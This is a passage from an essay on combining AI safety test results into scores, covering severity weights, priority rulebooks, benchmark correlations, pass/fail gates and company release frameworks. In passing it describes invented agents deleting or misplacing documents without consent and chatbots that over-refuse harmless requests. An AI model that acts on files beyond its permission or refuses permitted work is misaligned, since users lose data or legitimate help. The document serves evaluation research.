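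Rabanser and colleagues cite *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), for the formula. But Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence", because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all".

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of everything that could go wrong, with a probability and an amount of damage for each entry. They sort the list by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst entry downwards. This gives a curve that shows how likely the damage is to reach each level. For the three invented agents, the curves would look like this:

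| Agent | At least low severity | At least medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity violations in 1% of tasks | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium-severity violations in 2% of tasks | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The first agent breaks rules least often but is the only one with severe violations. Its curve crosses the other two, and Kaplan and Garrick write that nobody can readily say which of two risks is bigger when their curves cross. An analyst can still rank them by assigning a value to each level of damage and taking the average, but this causes "a great loss of information".

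Kaplan and Garrick add that one curve isn't enough, because the probabilities are also uncertain. The third-ranked agent in Princeton's table had two high-severity runs out of 130. If the runs were independent, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.4%. Kaplan and Garrick would draw a family of curves to show that range. They also treat different kinds of damage separately, such as loss of life and property damage.

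Multiplying severity by frequency is still reasonable for losses that add up. A shop that wrongly refunds €100 on 1% of orders loses as much in the long run as if it wrongly refunded €25 on 4% of them, so its owner can treat the two error patterns as equally bad. Multiplying is a bad guide when a single event could ruin the company or kill someone.

### Ratings that only give an order

The refund example works because €100 is four times €25. The ratings low, medium and high rank violations but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 fit that order, but so do 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With the second set, the three invented agents would no longer tie and would score 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996.

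Engineers have long faced this problem in failure mode and effects analysis, where they list the ways a product can fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection. Traditionally, they multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A brake failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a rattling door panel with 4, 4 and 4 gets 64, so the panel looks more urgent. Multiplying the ratings makes sense only if a failure with an occurrence rating of 2 happens twice as often as one with a rating of 1, which the scale doesn't guarantee.

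In 2019, the American and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". Engineers look up the three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. The table puts the most emphasis on severity and involves no multiplication. Its entries are still judgements, but anyone can look up a combination and object to the priority it was given.

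A risk matrix is a similar table with only two ratings, frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, points out that national and international standards encouraged the use of risk matrices, although little research has checked whether they improve decisions. He argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and that it can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

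For example, suppose a matrix splits both frequency and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into low and high at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 has an expected harm of 0.16, but the matrix rates it as low risk because it's low on both scales. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1 has an expected harm of only 0.06, but the matrix rates it as medium because its frequency is high. Such reversals are most common when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox shows that a matrix can then do worse than random guessing. Agents' violations may well follow this pattern, since Rabanser and colleagues found that most were of low or medium severity and that high-severity ones were rare.

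Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, but accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands. Better design helps somewhat. The Winton Centre's leaflet *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which members of the public used a matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. They still answered only 11 out of 18 questions correctly.

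Cox's criticism applies only partly to the Princeton group's safety score. The group measures frequency directly instead of rating it, so only the severity weights are arbitrary. Aviation regulators don't use severity weights at all. As Rabanser and colleagues describe, aircraft certification sorts failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and sets a separate maximum probability for each class. For catastrophic failures, the target is one per billion flight hours. An aircraft can't make up for missing that target by having fewer minor faults, so regulators don't have to decide how many minor faults equal a crash.

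### Where the weights come from

Most severity weights come from expert judgement. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and aggregation is subjective, and the penalty coefficients for CARLA's driving test were also chosen by hand. Few safety benchmarks grade severity, and most of those give no principled justification for their levels.

The Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal), also only ranks severity. An injury graded 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one graded 2. Giving each grade a monetary value shows how many times worse one injury is than another. The US Department of Transportation has valued a minor injury at 0.3% of a death and a serious one at 10.5%. By that standard, a death counts 333 times as much as a minor injury, while the worst outcome in Princeton's score counts only four times as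 much as the mildest. Privacy leaks and false reports are harder to value this way because they have no agreed price.

Severity can also be measured physically. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, measures a collision with a pedestrian by the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains. This measure has a natural unit and makes a fast collision count for much more than a slow one. But it can't be compared directly with crossing a solid line, so it helps only within one type of violation.

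The choice of weights matters most when one agent has few severe violations and another has many mild ones. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 runs. One deletes a document 10 times and does nothing else wrong, while the other puts a document in the wrong folder 60 times. A deletion has a weight of 1.

| Weight of a misplaced document | Agent that deletes | Agent that misplaces | Higher score |
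|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.985 | Agent that deletes |
| 0.167 | 0.990 | 0.990 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.994 | Agent that misplaces |
| 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.9998 | Agent that misplaces |

With the ratio between Princeton's high and low weights, the agent that destroys documents looks safer. A tester can report the break-even point, which here is six misplaced documents per deletion. A reader who would rather clear up six misplaced documents than lose one for good should prefer the second agent, and doesn't need to choose an exact weight.

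### Priority orders instead of weights

Some trade-offs seem wrong whatever weights a score uses. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road, and a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Leaving the lane gave priority to a person's safety in the first case and to passenger comfort in the second. Chang and colleagues argue that benchmarks with weighted scores, such as NAVSIM and CARLA's contest, don't make explicit which rules have priority.

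One way to state priorities among rules is a rulebook, a method that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, in any convenient unit (for example, time spent above the limit for speeding). The rulebook ranks the rules by priority. Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

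If every rule has its own rank, the result is a lexicographic order, in which lower-ranked rules only break ties. A rulebook that ranks the rule against deleting documents above the rule against misplacing them would always rank an agent that misplaces documents above one that deletes them. It would also avoid comparing metres with newtons, because it never adds measurements for different rules.

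A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, such as protecting property and protecting animals. If one drive is better for property and another is better for animals, the rulebook may not rank either drive above the other. This is inconvenient for anyone who needs a complete ranking, but it's less misleading than a ranking based on a weight that nobody can defend.

Censi and colleagues show in an experiment that the order of the rules can matter as much as the choice of weights. They fed a car's planning software false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and couldn't stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to slow down. They then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the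 car's fault priority over avoiding those that would be someone else's. This protected the company from liability, but the car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

Rulebooks can still include weights, because Censi and colleagues allow engineers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In another experiment, a stationary vehicle blocked a car that had to change lanes before a junction. The car had to balance avoiding sharp turns with not changing lanes too close to the junction. Changing the weight of the rule on sharp turns changed the car's path.

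### When a tiny gain outranks everything else

The main objection to a strict priority order is that a tiny improvement on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose one agent deletes a document in 10 of 1,000 runs and makes no other mistakes. Another deletes a document in 9 of 1,000 runs and puts documents in the wrong folder in all 1,000. If the rule against deletion comes first, the second agent ranks higher.

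Chance makes this worse. Suppose two agents each have a true deletion rate of 1%. If each is tested on 1,000 runs, they will have the same number of deletions only about 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, luck on the top rule decides the ranking, and the results for all the other rules have no effect.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, proposes a threshold for each rule. Only the part of the risk above the threshold counts:

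Counted risk = risk − threshold, or 0 if the risk is below the threshold

Two options below the threshold on the top rule are then tied, so the next rule decides. Wongpiromsarn illustrates this with an invented case in which a car approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement at 15 metres per second. The chance that one of them will step into the road is small, but it rises if the car slows down, because a pedestrian may think the driver is giving way. The measure of harm is the square of the car's speed when it hits someone.

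| Car's action | Chance of a collision | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard and stop | 0% | – | 0 |
| Keep going but move over by 1 metre | 0% | – | 0 |

Keeping the same speed has a lower expected harm than slowing down gently, but a higher worst-case harm (225 against 175). A strict priority order that puts collisions first and lane keeping second favors braking hard over both, because this avoids any collision and keeps the car in its lane. The car would then make an emergency stop every time it met this situation, although nobody steps into the road in about 98% of such cases.

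If the engineer accepts a collision risk of up to 0.1%, keeping the same speed becomes the best choice, because it violates none of the other rules. That threshold would be far too high on a real road, since the car would hit someone about once in every 1,000 such encounters. If the engineer accepts no risk of collision but allows the car to move over by a metre, moving over becomes better than braking. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no choice is always best, because the answer depends on how risk is measured and how much of it is acceptable.

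Thresholds answer the objection only for small risks. If two agents both exceed the threshold for deletions, a tiny difference in their deletion rates still outweighs everything else. Someone also has to choose the thresholds, which is about as hard as choosing weights. But a threshold is easier to discuss in public than a weight, because people who have never seen the formula can understand "at most one deletion per 10,000 runs".

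A second reply is to count only whether the system broke a rule, not by how much. Chang and colleagues describe an "error value" that adds up the weights of all violated rules, where a rule with *m* rules below it in the order has a weight of 2ᵐ. In their example with four rules, avoiding collisions has a weight of 8, the next rule has 4, and two rules about keeping clear of other vehicles have 1 each. Breaking all three lower rules adds up to 6, which is less than the 8 for a collision. Making a collision slightly gentler doesn't lower the error value, so a tiny improvement on one rule can't outweigh a serious lapse on another. The drawback is that a light contact and a fatal crash get the same value.

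The error value preserves the priority order only within a single run. If a tester adds up error values over many runs, nine runs that each break one of the clearance rules (9 points) look worse than one run with a collision (8 points). Less severe violations can then together outweigh a collision, which the priority order was supposed to prevent.

Engineers can also sort many rules into a few priority groups, so that priority is absolute only between groups. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen groups. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a more recent system, which has 25 rules with numbered priority levels. Avoiding pedestrians and cyclists is at level 10 and avoiding other vehicles is at level 9, an order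 few people would dispute. It is much less obvious that a rule against driving alongside another vehicle at a similar speed, at level 6, should rank above one against getting too close to a sideways collision, at level 3. The designers would have to defend that order just as they would have to defend a set of weights.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid rules handle everyday conflicts badly, such as obeying the law versus keeping passengers comfortable at an empty junction. They instead give each person's concerns an adjustable weight and add a function that discourages the car from ignoring anyone completely. Weighting makes sense for choices between comfort and travel time, where most people would accept some exchange, but it is less convincing for a choice between comfort and a pedestrian's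 life.

Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their hierarchy and comfort and progress at the bottom. They consider every other priority between groups of rules open to discussion. They think the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set in national and global regulations after an informed public debate, rather than by engineers.

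## When is one number justified, and what should stand beside it?

Suppose a company must choose one of five agents that have each been tested on 20 constraints. Unless one agent does at least as well as the others on every constraint, someone has to decide how to weigh better results on some constraints against worse results on others. A scoring formula makes that weighting explicit. Without one, whoever reads the results does the weighing privately, and perhaps differently for each agent.

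Publishing a score's formula lets outsiders check it in a way they can't check an overall impression. Because the CARLA contest had published its formula, outsiders could show that the old driving score rewarded cars for stopping early, and the organisers then changed the score.

A pooled score can also reveal changes that are too small to detect in a single category. Suppose a chatbot's compliance falls from 98% to 96% in each of 12 categories, with 100 tests per category. Within one category, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two versions by about 2.4 points, so it could easily explain a two-point drop. When all 1,200 tests are pooled, chance typically moves the difference by only about 0.7 points, so it would rarely produce a drop that large.

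The last argument for a single number is that people read short summaries and skip long tables. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining national statistics into one index, says such an index is easier to interpret than many separate indicators and attracts public attention. It also warns that an index "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction isn't transparent. Transparency doesn't fully solve this, because AILuminate's grading rule is public and a buyer still can't tell from a grade of "Excellent" where the violations were.

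A single number is easiest to defend when the constraints measure one underlying trait, breaking any of them does similar harm, and good results on one can reasonably make up for bad results on another. A test of whether an agent asks before deleting records, repeated in 50 similar applications, probably meets all three conditions. Most safety scores cover much more varied behaviour.

### Do safety benchmarks measure one trait?

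If several benchmarks measure the same trait, averaging them cancels some of their errors, as with several thermometers in one room. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this idea on eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They used a statistical method from human testing that estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each prompt:

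Chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. That chance rises more sharply with ability when the prompt's discrimination is higher. A "safe" response is one that earns credit on the benchmark, which for one of the eight benchmarks means answering a harmless request.

This gave each model eight ability estimates, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then looked for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations among these estimates across the 134 models with complete results. One trait explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the version with three traits met the usual standard for a good fit.

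| Trait | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

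An unweighted average of the eight benchmarks therefore includes three that reward strict refusal and one that penalizes it. A model that gains 10 points on each of the three refusal benchmarks and loses 20 on OR-Bench-Hard raises its average by 1.25 points, although it may just be refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

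The exact number of traits is uncertain. A variant of one statistical check supported two traits instead of three, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between the two counts. The three groups also match the three kinds of scoring in the last column of the table, so some of the separation may come from the scoring. For example, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal group.

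For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test that makes up a fifth of HELM Safety's mean score, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

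The opposition between refusal and over-refusal is better supported. Both studies found it, and a shared scoring method would normally make results more similar, not opposed. Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. Within HarmBench, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.451 between refusing ordinary harmful requests and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

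There is less evidence for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks in pairs, with about 20 models per pair, and found correlations from −0.33 to +0.30. The paper does not infer a common safety trait from these results, but they can't rule one out either. With so few models, leaving out a single developer's models could put the highest correlation anywhere between +0.03 and +0.48.

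A score can be useful without measuring a single trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn baby's health that needn't correlate with one another. But averaging such signs doesn't cancel measurement errors the way averaging several measures of one trait can. Whoever designs the score has to argue that the parts belong together and that the weights suit the decision.

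### When can good results make up for bad ones?

The weights in a weighted average set how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, the OECD points out, though people often think of them as measures of importance. If security has a weight of 0.3 and formatting a weight of 0.1, a three-point gain in formatting offsets a one-point loss in security. According to the OECD's handbook, neither an arithmetic nor a geometric mean is suitable if an analyst decides that economic growth can't make up for environmental damage.

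An office might accept an average of formatting errors and missing fields, because its staff can correct either with about the same effort. An average that also included unauthorised payments would be hard to defend.

Correlation alone doesn't settle how much each part should count. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlate at 0.88. If they measure the same thing, counting both fully gives it double weight, but they could also be two separate steps in adopting technology. Similarly, a tester has to look at the prompts as well as the statistics to tell whether HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89, measure the same thing.

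### Ranking by many criteria

One way to avoid exchange rates is to use only the order in which each test ranks the systems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case:

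- The method always produces a consistent order.
- If every voter prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. This breaks the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, to which they then add a fourth model, D:

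| Tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie with 10 wins each. Adding D puts B ahead by 19 wins to 16, although A and B keep the same relative order on every task. The paper's figures imply 17 wins for A, but B would still lead.

Zhang and Hardt also searched for models that, when added to 11 real benchmarks, would change the order of the top fifth as much as possible. In more than half of the benchmarks, the added models could move at least one model by half the length of the top fifth or more. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so an ordinary new entry would probably change less.

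Comparing each pair of models by majority vote avoids this problem but can produce a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked models on a logic test by accuracy, speed and output length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large knowledge test.

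Majority votes give a consistent order under some conditions, for example when all the models fit on a line where each criterion has one best point and ranks models lower the farther they are from it. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria that Gordienko and colleagues examined, all 57 subjects met this condition. Chatbots lined up from permissive to cautious might meet it too, with tests of harmful compliance favouring the cautious end and tests of over-refusal favouring the permissive end.

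Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging scores, because averages use more information than the order of the agents. Testing agent D doesn't change agent A's average compliance rate. But averaging again requires weights and a common scale. Whichever method a tester uses, the top-ranked agent may still delete records without consent in half its runs.

### What to report beside the score

A company that has found the best of five agents still has to decide whether it is good enough to release. Here is a short report on an invented agent, tested in 1,000 runs with 20 constraints that apply in every run:

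| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 99.2% (160 violations in 20,000 checks) |
| Clean-run rate | 91.0% (95% interval: 89.1% to 92.6%) |
| Three worst constraints | Asks before deleting, 94.0%; stays in its folder, 96.0%; reports errors, 97.5% |
| Severe violations | 60 deletions without consent, 4 of them irreversible |
| Gates | Failed 1 of 5: deletion without consent in 6.0% of runs (95% interval: 4.7% to 7.7%), against a limit of 0.1% |
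| Profile | All 20 compliance rates, in an appendix |

The compliance rate looks excellent, but the count of severe violations and the failed gate show that the agent isn't ready to work unsupervised. Adding 100 easy checks wouldn't change the count or the gate result. The developer can start with the three worst constraints, although their rates are probably a little too low because the tester picked them after seeing the results. A company with different priorities can apply its own limits to the profile.

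Gates suit constraints where good results elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. The tester should choose the gates and their limits before the test, because afterwards it will be tempting to set each limit just below what the agent achieved.

### How many tests a gate needs

A gate is only as good as the evidence that a system has passed it. If the true violation rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the 95% confidence level. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small,

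p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, finding no violations in 300 tests means the true violation rate is probably below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 means it is probably below 0.1%.

Testing each of 20 constraints 3,000 times takes 60,000 tests. If each test needs its own agent run and a run costs $1, testing every new version costs $60,000. One run can test several constraints, so 3,000 runs would be enough if all 20 applied in every run. If each applied in only 5% of runs, the tester would need about 60,000 runs.

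The tester doesn't need stricter gates just because there are 20 of them. If even one constraint has a true violation rate of 0.1%, the system has only a 5% chance of passing that gate, so it can't have a better chance of passing all 20. But a good system is very likely to fail. A system with a true rate of 0.01% on every constraint, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing each gate but only a 0.25% chance of passing all 20. It will commit six violations on average in 60,000 tests, and a single violation is enough to fail it.

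The tester can correct this by running more tests and allowing a few violations. In each row of this table, a system with a true violation rate of 0.1% on a constraint still has only a 5% chance of passing the gate for that constraint.

| Violations allowed per constraint | Tests per constraint | Total tests | Chance that the good system passes all 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 0.25% |
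| 1 | 4,740 | 94,800 | 18% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126,000 | 59% |
| 4 | 9,150 | 183,000 | 95% |

Treating the good system fairly therefore takes about three times as many tests. Repeating a failed test until the system passes would require fewer tests but weaken the gate, because a bad system with two attempts has nearly a 10% chance of passing. A better way to reduce testing is to keep the 0.1% limit only for the few most harmful violations. Four constraints with that limit and 16 with a 1% limit need 16,800 tests if the tester allows no violations, though the good system would still fail about four times out of five.

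Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score on some benchmarks from about ten prompts by choosing each prompt according to the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. This is useful for comparing models or following one through training, but it can't show that a failure is rare, because a violation rate of up to 26% is still plausible after ten safe responses. They also dropped prompts on which every model got the same result, since these don't help to tell models apart, but a prompt that every model fails could be the most important one for a release decision.

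The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A tester who writes 300 versions of each of ten prompts will have 3,000 results, but may have little more evidence than ten prompts would give.

### Euro NCAP's minimum for each area

Euro NCAP, the organisation that publishes star ratings for the safety of new cars in Europe, combines gates with scores. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car gets up to 100 points in each of four areas and needs a minimum in every area for each number of stars. Here are two invented cars under the 2026 rules:

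| | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | Post-crash safety | Weighted average | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for five stars | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | – | – |
| Car A | 62 | 72 | 81 | 82 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Car B | 95 | 95 | 74 | 95 | 84.5 | 4 |

Car B has the higher average but gets fewer stars because it protects people less well in a crash. Euro NCAP uses the weighted average only to choose the best cars of the year in each class.

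The protocol does allow a little compensation among the first three areas, where up to five surplus points in one can fill a gap in a neighbouring one. With 75 points for crash protection, car B could use five surplus points from crash avoidance to get its fifth star. Euro NCAP introduced this rule mainly to make the rating more stable, since under a strict limit a tiny difference in a test result can change the rating by a whole star.

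Points within an area still add up, so a high total could hide a serious weakness. A car with full marks for front, side and rear impacts would have 80 points for crash protection even if it got none for protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Two other rules guard against this. A car can't get five stars if any body region is rated red, which for pedestrians and cyclists means every test point in the region is red. And a car with fewer than 10 of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists gets no credit for avoiding frontal collisions with them, so it loses up to 20 points for crash avoidance.

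The minimums also rise over time to give manufacturers a chance to adapt. Car A's results would earn four stars in 2027 and three from 2028, so a buyer comparing star ratings also needs to know the test year.

### ADMITBench's checks before scoring

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply gates to language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly recognise that a reactor's cooling has failed but recommend an action based on a faulty flow reading. Its advice must pass five checks before it gets a score:

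1. The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is reliable and fits the state of the plant.
3. The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action.
4. Plant procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

Advice that passes all five checks gets a weighted score for its quality. Advice that fails any of them gets no score, rather than a zero, and is left out of the ranking. The checks also accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct actions when the situation calls for them, so a model can pass by stopping at the right moment. Completion under Policy gives an agent that stops a zero.

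Leaving failed advice unscored can make average scores misleading. Suppose one model passes the checks in 10 of 100 cases with an average quality of 0.95, and another passes in 90 with an average of 0.85. The first model looks better if the average covers only the scored cases. Similarly, Gemma-4 got 100% on a cybersecurity test from two readable answers. Misra and colleagues recommend reporting how many pieces of advice failed each check, treating the combined score as secondary, and showing how that score changes with other plausible weights.

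The framework is still at an early stage. Misra and colleagues have written rules for two kinds of plant, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, but their white paper gives no results for any model.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of AI systems, but it has the same problem of combining very different results. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

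The overall grade isn't very sensitive to the grade for existential safety. Anthropic's overall score was 2.66, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If the six areas count equally, an F for existential safety would have lowered the score to about 2.4, which is still a C+.

Using each company's lowest grade instead would make the weakness obvious but hide other differences. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Meta, which has one F, would get the same grade as Mistral, which has five. The Future of Life Institute avoids both problems by printing all six of a company's grades beside its overall grade.

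The index gets only partial support from the argument that a published formula is open to criticism. The seven experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Some of the evidence is itself an average, such as a company's result on HELM Safety, one of the 37 indicators.

### System cards and release decisions

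AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. These can give quite detailed profiles, such as the eight category scores in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant. But a list of scores becomes a set of gates only if the company also states the minimum score it requires in each category for release.

For the most serious risks, such limits belong in a company's safety framework, a separate document describing how the company will assess dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The Future of Life Institute reviewed these frameworks using evidence up to June 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller versions, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

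Who decides on a release matters as much as the threshold. According to the institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so a model there could fail a test without consequence.
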